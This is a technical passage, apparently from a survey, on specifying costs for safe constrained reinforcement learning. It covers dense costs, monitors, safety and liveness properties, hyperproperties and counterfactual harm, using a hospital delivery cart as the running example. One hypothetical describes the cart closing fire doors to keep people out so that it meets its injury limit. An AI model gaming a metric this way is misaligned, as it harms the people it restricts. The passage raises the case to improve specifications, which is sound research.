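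For the cart, this formula would penalize approaching people rather than touching them. Suppose the cart passes three people in a corridor, each time closing the distance from 5 metres to 1 and then moving away. The total cost is 12, although the cart touches nobody. A limit of zero would forbid the cart from approaching anyone. Yet a cart that stays pressed against someone adds no further cost, because the distance doesn't change.

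The cost of 12 comes from setting negative values to zero. Otherwise, moving away would cancel the cost of approaching, and the total would be the starting distance minus the final distance, regardless of the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) studies terms that cancel in this way as additions to a reward. With the right treatment of discounting, they leave the best policies unchanged, and under some conditions on how states connect, no other additions are guaranteed to do so.

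Since designing a cost by hand was difficult, He and colleagues automated the search. They added a second cost to the indicator, computed by a small neural network with 41 parameters from the robot's distance sensors. The search started with 50 random networks. For each network, they trained one CPO agent and one PPO agent with a multiplier, and scored the network by the two agents' average indicator cost. They kept the best 10%, preferring higher reward once enough networks had reached zero violations, and produced the next generation by adding noise to the parameters or rescaling them. The seven generations they show, with 50 networks each and two agents per network, amount to 700 training runs. Many of these runs involved violations, which is acceptable only in simulation.

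The search used one environment, where a simple robot had to reach a goal while avoiding dangerous areas. He and colleagues then tested the selected cost there and in three environments with a different task, different hazards or both. Both algorithms quickly reached zero violations in all four environments with the added cost, but neither did without it. Both also earned less reward with the added cost. The violation results were the same for a wheeled car. With Doggo, only PPO with a multiplier reached zero violations, and CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the added cost.

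A map of the winning cost shows that it mostly adds a margin around each hazard. He and colleagues compared it with margins set by hand. Margins of 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 times did not eliminate violations. A margin of three times did, but with much less reward than the winning cost. The winning cost eliminated violations only when combined with the indicator. On its own, it led to fewer violations than the indicator alone, but not zero.

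A denser cost is easier to learn from, but it is generally a different specification, so the old limit no longer means the same thing. AutoCost set a limit of zero on the sum of the two costs, but that sum stayed well above zero even as the number of actual violations fell to zero. AutoCost could show that the agents were safe only because it still measured the indicator separately. A hospital could likewise use a denser cost to train the cart and the count of contacts to decide whether to accept it.

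### Moving the cost earlier

A cost can be made denser without changing the specification if each run's total cost stays the same. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) considers harm that produces a cost only at the end of a run, and spreads that cost over the earlier steps so that the critic has something to learn from at every step. For every policy and every multiplier, the return minus the weighted cost is unchanged, so the best policies are also unchanged.

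With perfect prediction, each step's cost is the change in the probability of eventual harm during that step. Suppose a round ends at the first contact. The probability of contact is 10% at the start, 40% once the cart enters a crowded corridor, and 100% when it can no longer brake in time. If the first step's cost includes the starting probability, the costs are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1. If the corridor clears instead and the probability falls from 40% to zero, that step has a cost of −0.4 and the total is 0, which is correct for a round without contact.

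The totals must be undiscounted, because discounting gives the same cost more weight when it occurs earlier. The agent must also learn the probabilities, which it can't do from runs without any harm.

### A memory of harmful states

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, also adds a cost near harmful states, but reduces it as training goes on. It compresses and stores the harmful states that the previous version of the policy visited, then compares each new state with the ten most similar stored ones. The similarity is 1 for identical states and about 0.09 for states 0.1 apart in the compressed space. The added cost is the square root of the summed similarities, rescaled for stability.

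A weight controls how much this cost counts. The weight rises when the critic's predictions are below the costs of sampled runs, falls when they are above, and also shrinks over time. Gao and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and unlimited updates, the critic's estimates converge to the correct values for the original cost. In theory, the added cost is therefore a temporary correction to the algorithm and doesn't permanently change the specification.

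MICE was tested on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, using six training runs per method and a cost limit of 25. It had far fewer violations during training than the standard methods, with similar or better reward. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its cost estimates were also much closer to the measured costs.

Inflating the estimates by a constant did not work as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. This makes sense, because a constant adds the same cost to safe and dangerous states, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer the safe ones. But the memory contains only harmful states the agent has visited, so it is empty until the agent visits one.

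### When the data contain no harm

An agent can avoid some real harm by practising in a *world model*, a simulator learned from experience. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents this way. Over 14-step stretches, the model underestimated the actual cost in 17 of 18 training runs. The underestimate was 33% in a simulated battle, where the cost was the number of units lost, and 35% for a running robot with a speed limit.

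They therefore adjust the multiplier using the cost of real episodes, while the policy learns from imagined ones. In the battle, with eight soldiers and a limit of zero losses, this method averaged 2.05 losses, compared with 2.49 when the multiplier was adjusted using imagined episodes. With three training runs each, the difference is too small to show which method is better. A multiplier fixed at 5 was far too strict, since the agents avoided combat, won no battles and incurred the maximum cost of 8.

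A multiplier based on real costs can make up for a model that predicts a third too little, but not for one that predicts zero. Shmueli and Shperberg show this with a problem that has one step and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the cost limit is zero. The agent chooses the action with the higher value of

$$r(a) - \lambda\,\hat{c}(a),$$

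where $\hat{c}$ is the cost that the model predicts. The safe action always has a value of 0. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 each time the agent takes the unsafe action.

| Predicted cost of the unsafe action | Its value to the agent | When the agent switches to the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | $1 - \lambda$ | after 11 updates |
| 2/3 (a third too low) | $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\lambda$ | after 16 updates |
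| 0 (no harm in the data) | $1$ | never |

The last row shows Shmueli and Shperberg's counterexample. The real cost is 1 every time, so the multiplier rises without limit. But the predicted cost it multiplies is zero, so the agent's choice never changes.

The problem is only partly due to the indicator. If the model predicted that the cart would touch someone, and the designer's test for $H$ ran on that predicted state, the result would be 1 even if no contact had ever happened. The problem arises because the model learns the cost from examples, and an indicator provides no examples of a nonzero cost before the first harm. If the model keeps learning, the agent's own violations will eventually enter the data and correct it, but only after real harm has occurred. A model trained on fixed data never receives this correction.

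### Writing the cost from a description

Fixed datasets often contain no harmful states when people take care to prevent accidents. If a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the recording ends in a state that is still harmless, but from which a collision may already be unavoidable. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with PROCO, a method in which a language model writes the cost as a program.

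The language model receives descriptions of the task and the safety constraint, with an instruction to be more cautious than the constraint requires. The program it writes is still an indicator, but for a larger set that includes states near the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues check that the program marks all of up to 100 recorded harmful examples as harmful. They also check that the share of recorded safe states it marks as harmful is within a chosen range. If the program fails either check, the language model gets the results and tries again.

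PROCO then learns a world model from the safe data and simulates short runs from recorded states, adding noise to the actions for variety. It keeps the simulated runs that enter the larger harmful set and uses them with a reachability method to estimate which recorded states are doomed. PROCO can run the program on any simulated state, so unlike the model in the counterexample, it does not have to learn the cost from examples.

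Xue and colleagues removed all harmful examples from the training data of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and added PROCO to three existing offline methods. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode was at most 10, and the table gives costs as multiples of that threshold.

| Method | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 → 8 of 17 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |
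| CAPS | 1 → 12 of 17 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0 → 15 of 17 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |

The improvement in safety and the loss of reward are both large. An average cost of 0.60 still means about six harmful steps per episode. Adding PROCO to FISOR still improved safety and reduced reward when the original data included all its harmful examples.

Safety was poor when Xue and colleagues left out the instruction to be cautious, and also when they used the language model's first program without checking it. A hospital with no recorded contacts could still check how many safe states the program marks as harmful, but not whether it detects a real contact.

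## Harms that depend on history or on other possible runs

A test for contact looks only at the present moment, but many hospital rules concern the order of events. Suppose the cart must not go from the isolation ward to the nursery without passing through the disinfection bay on the way. No position is harmful in itself, since the cart has deliveries to make in both wards. Compare two rounds:

- isolation ward, corridor, disinfection bay, corridor, nursery
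- disinfection bay, corridor, isolation ward, corridor, nursery

Only the second round breaks the rule, but the cart visits each position equally often in both. The two rounds therefore have the same state occupancy, and any undiscounted cost that depends only on position has the same total for both. Adding a cost to the move into the nursery doesn't distinguish them either, because the cart makes that move from the corridor both times.

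### One bit of memory

The designer can repair this by adding a bit $m$ to the state, which is 1 while the cart is contaminated. If $x_t$ is the cart's position at step $t$, the bit changes as follows:

$$m_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{t+1} \text{ is the isolation ward} \\ 0 & \text{if } x_{t+1} \text{ is the disinfection bay} \\ m_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$H$ now contains only the state "in the nursery with $m = 1$". In the first round, the bit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the cart never enters $H$. In the second, it takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and the cart enters $H$ at the last step. The enlarged state still works in a CMDP because the old bit and the new position determine the new bit.

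The simulator must not reset the bit between rounds. Otherwise a cart that ends one round in the isolation ward can begin the next by driving to the nursery at no cost. The agent should also observe the bit. If only the program that computes the cost can read it, a cart with no memory can't determine in the corridor whether the nursery is allowed. To be safe, it would have to disinfect before every nursery visit, even when it comes straight from the pharmacy.

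### Rules that a monitor can check

Computer scientists have a general theory of which rules allow this repair. Lamport introduced its basic terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something eventually will.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave both terms exact definitions. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a rule $P$ as the set of runs that it allows. The rule is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\sigma_{<i}$ that no continuation $\beta$ can rescue:

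$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_{<i}\,\beta \notin P.$$

Under Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property, every violation has occurred by some finite point in a run, and nothing that happens later can undo it. The definition doesn't require injury. One of their examples is first-come-first-served, which a program violates when it serves a request before an earlier one.

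A *monitor* is a machine that reads a run one state at a time and keeps a little memory. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986), the monitor has finitely many internal states, joined by arcs with conditions on them. If no arc fits the next state of the run, the monitor rejects the run. To get a harmful set, the designer adds an internal state called "broken" and leads all the missing arcs there. If $q$ is the monitor's state and $\delta$ its update rule, the enlarged system moves from $(s, q)$ to $(s', \delta(q, s'))$, and

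$$H' = \{(s, q) : q = \text{broken}\}.$$

A run breaks the rule exactly when the enlarged run enters $H'$. The contamination rule needs two working states, clean and contaminated. The rule against touching people needs only one, so its harmful set requires no memory.

This monitor never leaves the broken state, so an indicator of that state adds 1 to the cost at every remaining step. In an hour-long round with one step per second, a violation in the first minute would add at least 3,540 to the total cost, and one in the last minute would add at most 60. The designer can avoid this by splitting the state into "just broken" and "broken earlier" and putting only "just broken" in $H'$. The expected undiscounted total cost then equals the probability of breaking the rule, even though the round continues.

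The monitor doesn't identify states from which a violation is unavoidable. For example, it doesn't flag a contaminated cart that is moving too fast to stop before the nursery door, because the cart hasn't broken the rule yet. To find such states, the designer still has to compute the viability kernel, now on the enlarged state.

Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise Schneider's related result that a mechanism that enforces a rule by watching a run can enforce only safety properties. Access rules that depend on a user's earlier actions are safety properties. For example, *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) discusses a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file. This rule works like the contamination rule without a disinfection bay, because nothing resets the bit that records whether the program has read from a file.

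### The price of memory

Each monitor added multiplies the number of states by the number of states the monitor has. With 1,000 positions, the contamination bit gives 2,000 states, and ten such bits give 1,024,000. A neural network needs only ten more inputs to represent the ten bits, but the agent still has to learn what to do in the combinations that matter, some of which may rarely occur.

Some rules need much more than one bit of memory. If ten wards can each have one open request at a time, a monitor for first-come-first-served has to distinguish 9,864,101 possible waiting lists. If the number of open requests has no upper limit, no finite-state monitor is enough, although the rule is still a safety property.

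Moving objects enlarge the state in the same way. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), a robot has to avoid a janitor who wanders at random through a grid. Harm depends on both positions, so the paper combines a model of the robot with a model of its surroundings. On a grid of 100 squares, that gives 10,000 pairs of positions.

### From logic to counts

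A designer can also write the rule in a formal logic and derive the cost from it. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Model Checking*, do this with a method called PSyCo. A typical rule requires that, with probability at least $p$, a condition $\phi$ holds at every step of a run. PSyCo turns the steps where $\phi$ fails into a cost, usually an indicator, and requires the total cost $C$ of a run to be zero with that probability:

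$$P(C = 0) \ge p.$$

The constraint therefore limits the probability of any violation, and the count serves only as a training signal.

PSyCo also handles rules with "until". Suppose the cart starts a round contaminated and must stay out of the nursery until it has visited the disinfection bay. PSyCo counts the steps in the nursery before that visit, and adds 1 if the visit never happens. The cost is 3 if the cart spends three steps in the nursery and then disinfects, and 1 if it avoids both places. To compute this cost, the program has to track whether the cart has disinfected yet and detect when the run ends.

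In one of Belzner and Wirsing's tests, an agent follows a randomly moving particle for 50 steps. It should stay as close as possible without coming within a distance of 0.1, which counts as a collision. One or four collisions are allowed, depending on the version. A counter in the state records the collisions, and a step is harmful only if the agent is too close and the counter has passed this allowance. With an allowance of four, a run with seven collisions has a cost of 3. The agent did not observe the counter, so it could not become more careful after the fourth collision.

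The rule had to hold in at least 85% of runs, with 98% confidence. PSyCo starts by assuming that every success rate is equally plausible and updates that estimate after each run, so 24 runs in a row without a violation are enough. A hospital that required success in 99.99% of rounds would need about 39,000 in a row. During training, the share of runs that obeyed the rule settled just above 85%. Runs that broke the rule earned more reward, so the agents were using most of the failures that the 85% requirement allowed.

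### Rules without a deadline

"Until" rules work in PSyCo because its runs end. If the cart instead ran indefinitely and had to eventually return unused medicine to the fridge, a monitor could never report a violation, because the cart might still return the medicine later. Alpern and Schneider call such a rule a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the rule.

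A deadline turns the rule into a safety property. Checking a 30-minute deadline requires a timer with about 1,800 values at one step per second. The end of a round can also serve as the deadline. Belzner and Wirsing verify rules only up to the end of a run. They consider it unclear how to interpret a probabilistic requirement on a run that never ends, because every possible event almost surely happens eventually.

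A limit on the count can also make the cart return the medicine. Let $H$ contain the states in which the medicine is out of the fridge, and suppose there is no discounting. If the cart had any chance of never returning the medicine, the expected count would be infinite, so any finite limit rules this out. But the limit is stricter than the original rule, because it also restricts how long the medicine may be out on average.

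Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a rule for a medicine cart might require that its box stay locked until a nurse signs for it (safety) and that a nurse eventually sign (liveness). A harmful set can cover the box opening too early, but not the cart driving around forever with the box locked.

### Probabilities inside a rule

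A rule can also limit risk itself. A hospital might require at least a 95% probability that a round never reaches a state from which the chance of contact exceeds 10%. As with Lee and colleagues' threshold on the probability of failure, which states count as risky depends on the policy, so the designer can't list them in advance.

The designer also cannot just allow every action that some safe policy takes. Junges and colleagues give an example with two decisions, two actions at each, and a limit of 0.3 on the probability of reaching a bad state. Only one of the four combinations breaks the limit, with a probability of 0.36. Either of its actions is safe if the other decision goes differently. A filter that checks each action separately must therefore either permit the bad combination or forbid an action that is sometimes safe. A filter that stored the first choice could avoid this.

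Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, store the probabilities in the state. Their rules belong to safe PCTL, a logic in which rules about probabilities can contain other such rules, and in which a violation always shows in finite time. The enlarged state holds a true-or-false value for each part of the rule and a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1 for each probability in it, meant as a lower bound. At each step, the policy chooses an action and also the values and bounds for every possible next state. For a rule about avoiding harm, the local check in a harmless state is

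$$\nu(s) \le \sum_{a,\,s'} \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, \nu(s').$$

Suppose a corridor is equally likely to be empty or crowded, and the stored lower bound on the probability of avoiding contact is 1 if it is empty and 0.8 if it is crowded. The bound stored at the entrance must then be no more than their average, 0.9. A further check allows the policy to mark "the chance of avoiding contact is at least 90%" as true only where the stored bound is at least 0.9. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that if every reachable state passes its local checks, all the stored bounds and values are correct.

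These checks would not work for a liveness rule, such as one requiring that the medicine eventually be returned. Every state could have a bound of 1, each justified by the bound of the next state, even though the medicine was never returned. This problem does not arise with a rule about avoiding contact, because the rule is satisfied if the chain of bounds continues forever without contact.

Minimising the chance of harm doesn't always satisfy a nested rule. In one of Ohlmann and colleagues' examples, the policy with the lowest chance of harm avoids it with probability 3/4 but avoids all high-risk states with probability only 1/2. Another policy avoids the high-risk states with probability 2/3, so only that policy meets the required probability of 7/12.

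The bounds can take any value from 0 to 1, so the enlarged system has infinitely many states. Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm explores a finite part of them, and handles only rules that use neither "or" nor "at the next step". For these rules it finds a suitable policy whenever some policy could meet slightly stricter thresholds. It is an open question whether any algorithm can do this for all of safe PCTL. Their algorithm requires the transition probabilities as input, and the two test problems were small grids of 7 by 7 and 9 by 10 squares.

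### Rules that compare runs

Suppose the cart's route must not reveal which drug a patient is getting. There are two equally common drugs, X and Y, and two routes, north and south. Someone in the corridor can see the route but not the load.

| Policy | Route for X | Route for Y | Does the route reveal the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | north | north | no |
| Always south | south | south | no |
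| Split | north | south | yes |
| Reverse split | south | north | yes |

No single delivery is a violation by itself, because taking X north reveals which drug is being carried only if the policy would take Y south. A harmful set that rules out the split policy must include either X going north or Y going south, so it also rules out at least one of the two policies that reveal nothing.

A positive limit on a single cost doesn't solve this. Whatever cost each of the four combinations of drug and route has, the expected costs of the two "always" policies add up to half the sum of all four costs, and so do those of the two splits. So if both "always" policies meet the limit, at least one split does too. Adding memory doesn't help, because the argument works for any cost computed from one run at a time.

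Clarkson and Schneider call rules of this kind *hyperproperties*. An ordinary rule is a set of allowed runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of allowed systems, each described by all the runs it can produce. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) lists information flow, knowledge and robustness as requirements that need comparisons between runs. Some fairness rules do too, such as a rule that two patients who differ only in their insurance should wait equally long. Standard temporal logics refer to one run at a time, so Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) extended them to refer to several at once.

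Clarkson and Schneider's examples of hyperproperties also include a limit on the mean response time over all runs, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A positive limit on expected total cost also restricts an average over runs, so CMDPs can express some hyperproperties, namely those of this kind.

With two costs, they can even express the rule about the drugs. Let one indicator mark X going north and Y going south, let the other mark X going south and Y going north, and limit each expected cost to one half. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that X and Y go north, the limits require

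$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}q \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which together mean $p = q$. The route then reveals nothing. But neither indicator marks anything harmful, and the limits work only because the drugs are equally common. With many junctions, the designer would also need limits for each path that an observer could distinguish, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

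Clarkson and Schneider give a more general method for rules whose violation can be shown with a fixed number $k$ of finite runs. They prove that each such rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. For the cart, a tester could simulate two copies with different drugs in otherwise identical conditions, and let $H$ contain the pairs of states in which the two carts' routes have diverged. Using pairs squares the number of states, so a system with 1,000 states becomes one with a million.

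Comparing two copies of the system works for checking a finished policy that doesn't randomise. A cart that picks its route by coin toss reveals nothing about its load, but its two copies may take different routes by chance. For such systems, Clarkson and Schneider describe a rule that each observable sequence must have the same probability whatever the secret is. Training on pairs is harder than checking them, because an agent that controls both copies could look at both loads before choosing a common route, which a single cart can't do.

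Hyperproperties also complicate safety filters. Forbidding some of a system's runs never breaks a rule about single runs, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can break a rule about sets of runs. Suppose the cart chooses its route by coin toss, and a filter then blocks the bumpy north route whenever the cart is carrying X, which is fragile. Anyone who sees the cart going north then knows it is carrying Y.

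### Putting everything into the state

A defender of harmful sets could reply that these problems arise only because the state contains too little information. By definition, a state only has to predict what happens next. A contaminated cart drives like a clean one, so the cart's position can meet this definition and still omit information required to apply the rule. If the state contains the whole history of the run, every safety property becomes a harmful set, made up of the histories that already violate it. Clarkson and Schneider also allow states to include variables about the past or the future, and even the system's transition probabilities.

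For safety properties the reply is correct in principle. In practice, ten positions and 3,600 steps give up to $10^{3600}$ histories, and the cart never has the same history twice in a run. A monitor helps by keeping only the information the rule needs, but someone has to know what that information is, and labeling whole runs as harmful doesn't provide it. The relevant events must also be observable. If a nurse wipes the cart down by hand and nobody records it, the contamination bit is wrong.

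A richer record of the past doesn't help with liveness, because liveness depends on what happens in the future. The history of one run also doesn't include the other runs that the same policy could have produced, or what would have happened under a default action.

The designer could also write the whole policy into the state and let $H$ contain every state whose policy leaks information. But the indicator would then be 1 at every step under a leaking policy and 0 at every step under any other, whatever the cart did, so the agent couldn't learn from it which action to change. The designer would also need some other way to find out which policies leak before defining $H$.

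## Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

People often judge whether something caused harm by asking what would have happened otherwise. An indicator cost does not include that comparison, because it depends only on the states the cart actually visits.

When a visitor reading a phone walks into the cart parked in its usual bay, the cost is 1, even though the cart did nothing to cause the contact.

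Now suppose the cart takes a long detour and delivers a medicine late, and as a result a patient fails to recover. The cart touched nobody, so the cost is 0. Adding "a patient fails to recover" to $H$ would overcount the harm. If 90 patients in 100 recover when the medicine is on time and 80 when it is late, a cart that is always late has a cost of 20 per 100 patients. But if lateness never helps anyone, 10 of those 20 would not have recovered even if the medicine had been on time.

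A broad $H$ can also give the agent a reason to interfere with people. Suppose $H$ contains any injury in a certain corridor, whoever causes it, and each injury counts once. The limit is 0.05 injuries per round, but people slip and hurt themselves there 0.06 times per round on average, however the cart drives, so even a cart that never touches anyone exceeds the limit. If the cart can close the corridor's fire doors by radio, it can meet the limit by keeping people out for a fifth of the round. Keeping them out for half of it would cut these injuries to 0.03, and the cart could then drive faster and cause up to 0.02 injuries per round itself without exceeding the limit.

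### A causal definition of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a definition that philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if that person would have been better off had the agent not taken it. Since "not taking it" could mean many things, they compare the action with a specific *default action*, written $\bar a$. The *counterfactual harm* of taking action $a$ in situation $x$, with outcome $y$, is

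$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\},$$

where $U$ is how good the result is for the person and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default action would have had. The probability takes into account what actually happened. To calculate it, one needs a causal model that separates the agent's action from everything else that affects the outcome, such as a patient's genes or a visitor's path. The model keeps those other factors as they were and changes only the action.

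If the default is that the cart is parked in its bay, the visitor with the phone walks into it either way, so the harm is zero. If the cart had parked in a doorway instead, the harm would be positive even though the cart was standing still, because the visitor would have met no obstacle under the default. The late medicine also counts as harm if the default is to deliver it on time.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Suppose that whether a patient would survive untreated, whether treatment 1 works on them and whether they are allergic to treatment 2 are independent. With no treatment as the default, the shares of all patients are:

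| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If survival is all that matters to the patients, the last row is the expected harm. The expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the share of patients who are allergic but would have survived the disease. An indicator of death has an expected cost of 0.2 for both treatments, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Yet Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

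### Why actual outcomes are not enough

Richens and colleagues argue that no choice of cost can make this distinction everywhere without counterfactuals. Their claim covers fixes such as assigning a higher cost to a death after treatment 2 than to one after treatment 1. The argument has four steps.

They first take harm to be comparative, as defined above. This excludes accounts that define harm by a list of intrinsically bad states, such as pain or disability, roughly as a harmful set does. They object to such lists because stealing half of someone's lottery winnings harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in.

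They then set a minimal standard for avoiding harm, which is that an agent should not cause harm for no gain. An action that fails this standard is *strictly harmful*, meaning that some other action has a lower expected harm and at least as high an expected utility for the person.

A *factual* objective scores only the situation, the action and the actual outcome. The average score of each action depends only on how often each outcome follows it, so a factual objective ranks the actions the same way in any two environments with the same outcome frequencies.

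Two environments can have the same outcome frequencies and different harms. Suppose that in one population, everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated, and everyone who dies after treatment 2 would have lived. In a second population, the treatments are reversed. In clinical trials of either population, 50% would survive untreated and 80% would survive with either treatment. But treatment 2 has a harm of 0.2 in the first population, and treatment 1 has a harm of 0.2 in the second. An agent that prefers one treatment on the basis of a factual objective will therefore choose the more harmful treatment in one of the populations.

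The resulting theorem applies when there are a default action and at least two others, and each action's best outcome is better than the worst outcome of every other action. Under these conditions, for any factual objective, there is some change in how outcomes arise after which maximising the objective can lead to strictly harmful actions. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help, because the problem is in the objective.

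The proof restricts the agent to choices other than the default action. This restriction is necessary because the default always has zero harm, so an objective that always ranks it first can never lead to a strictly harmful action. An agent with that objective is useless if the default is to leave every patient untreated.

### How far this applies to an indicator cost

An indicator cost depends only on actual states, so subtracting it from the reward with a fixed penalty gives a factual objective. The theorem applies directly to this objective for a single decision, but Richens and colleagues do not prove it for cost limits or long runs. The example of the two populations still applies under a cost limit, because both treatments have the same expected reward and the same expected cost in both populations. An algorithm that receives only rewards and costs therefore has no basis for acting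 differently in the two populations.

The theorem doesn't state how likely a damaging change is, or that an indicator cost lets harm grow without bound. In fact, a limit on the cost also limits counterfactual harm of the listed kind. Let $K$ be the number of harmful steps in a run, and let $K^*$ be the number there would have been under a default policy $\mu$ in the same circumstances. If fewer harmful steps are all that matters, the harm of the run is $\max(0, K - K^*)$. Since $K^*$ is never negative,

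$$\max\{0,\; J_c(\pi) - J_c(\mu)\} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\max(0, K - K^*)] \;\le\; J_c(\pi).$$

If a hospital limits expected contact to 0.05 seconds per round, the cart therefore causes, on average, at most 0.05 seconds of contact per round that the default would have avoided, whatever the default is. However, the indicator counts contacts that the cart didn't cause, doesn't distinguish between policies with the same count but different amounts of harm, and misses harm outside $H$, such as the late medicine.

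A designer could reduce the overcounting by restricting $H$ to contacts while the cart is moving. Contacts with a parked cart would no longer count, and in most wards this may be good enough. But if the cart braked right in front of a running nurse and the nurse hit it just after it stopped, that contact wouldn't count either.

### Losses that the agent did not cause

Richens and colleagues give an example similar to the one about the closed fire doors. Alice invests \$80 and expects a return with a mean of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add \$10, or cancel the investment and return the \$80.

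An assistant that maximises the average return minus a penalty on its variance never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the assistant cancels the investment. The trade would leave Alice better off in every case, but it does not change the variance that comes from the market, which the objective penalises as if the assistant had created it.

If the assistant is instead penalised for counterfactual harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, it never cancels. It makes the clever trade only if the penalty is more than about 12 times the harm, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

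A limit on counterfactual harm removes the cart's reason to close the fire doors. People who slip in the corridor would also have slipped under the default, so their injuries add nothing to the harm, and preventing them doesn't reduce it. This depends on the maximum with zero in the formula. If the designer instead required only that the average number of injuries be no higher than under the default, the cart could close the doors, prevent 0.06 falls per round, and cause 0.06 injuries of its own elsewhere.

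### Training with a limit on harm

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) used counterfactual harm as a constraint in reinforcement learning. They constrained harm rather than collisions partly because a limit of zero collisions is impossible to meet when some collisions are unavoidable. An agent can always meet a limit of zero harm by following the default policy, which does no harm compared with itself.

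At each state that the agent visits, their method asks how the run would have gone if the default policy had taken over from there. Let $G_\pi$ be the worst future violation under the learned policy, and $G_\mu$ the worst under the default policy, starting from the same state and with the same random disturbances. A violation is positive if the agent breaks the safety rule and negative if it has room to spare. The harm is

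$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; G_\pi - \max(0, G_\mu)\}\bigr].$$

With the inner maximum, the agent doesn't have to keep a wider safety margin than the rule requires, even if the default policy would have kept one. The simulator runs the default policy for four or five steps, and a neural network estimates the rest.

One test used a simulated rover in a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip on the floor. Its default policy was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the middle. The other test used a lorry that had to park its trailer, and its default policy was to brake hard and hold the wheel still. For the lorry, a faster collision counted as a larger violation.

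Vaskov and colleagues compared their method with several others, including the indicator cost of Roy and colleagues. They tested each policy from 20,000 random starting states. From half of the rover's starting states and 22% of the lorry's, the default policy could not avoid a violation. The table gives the probability that a policy did harm, meaning it caused a violation or made one worse than it would have been under the default policy.

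| Constraint in training | Starting states in training | Rover | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total indicator cost (Roy and colleagues) | safe ones only | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Probability of any violation | safe ones only | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Probability of any violation, no higher than the default's | all | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Probability of harm | all | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Amount of harm | all | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Agents trained with the best harm constraint were less likely to cause harm than those trained with the indicator cost on both tasks, with probabilities of 0.02 against 0.06 for the rover and 0.11 against 0.18 for the lorry. But a different version of the harm constraint was best on each task. The agents with the total indicator cost also trained only from starting states chosen to be safe, although the test included many others. The fairest comparison is with the third row, where the agents trained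 from all starting states. In that comparison, the rover's probability of harm falls from 0.04 to 0.02. For the lorry, the version that limits the probability of harm barely improves on 0.19, and only the version that also accounts for severity is clearly better. Vaskov and colleagues explain that the lorry could avoid harm entirely only by braking at exactly the maximum rate, which its randomised policy rarely did.

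The measure also favours methods that trained on it. The gains were smaller on a more neutral measure, which is how often agents stayed safe from starts where the default policy did. Agents with the total indicator cost stayed safe 96% of the time with the rover and 93% with the lorry, compared with 99% and 94% for agents with the best harm constraints. The agents with harm constraints also reached the goal slightly more often, so their extra safety didn't come from standing still.

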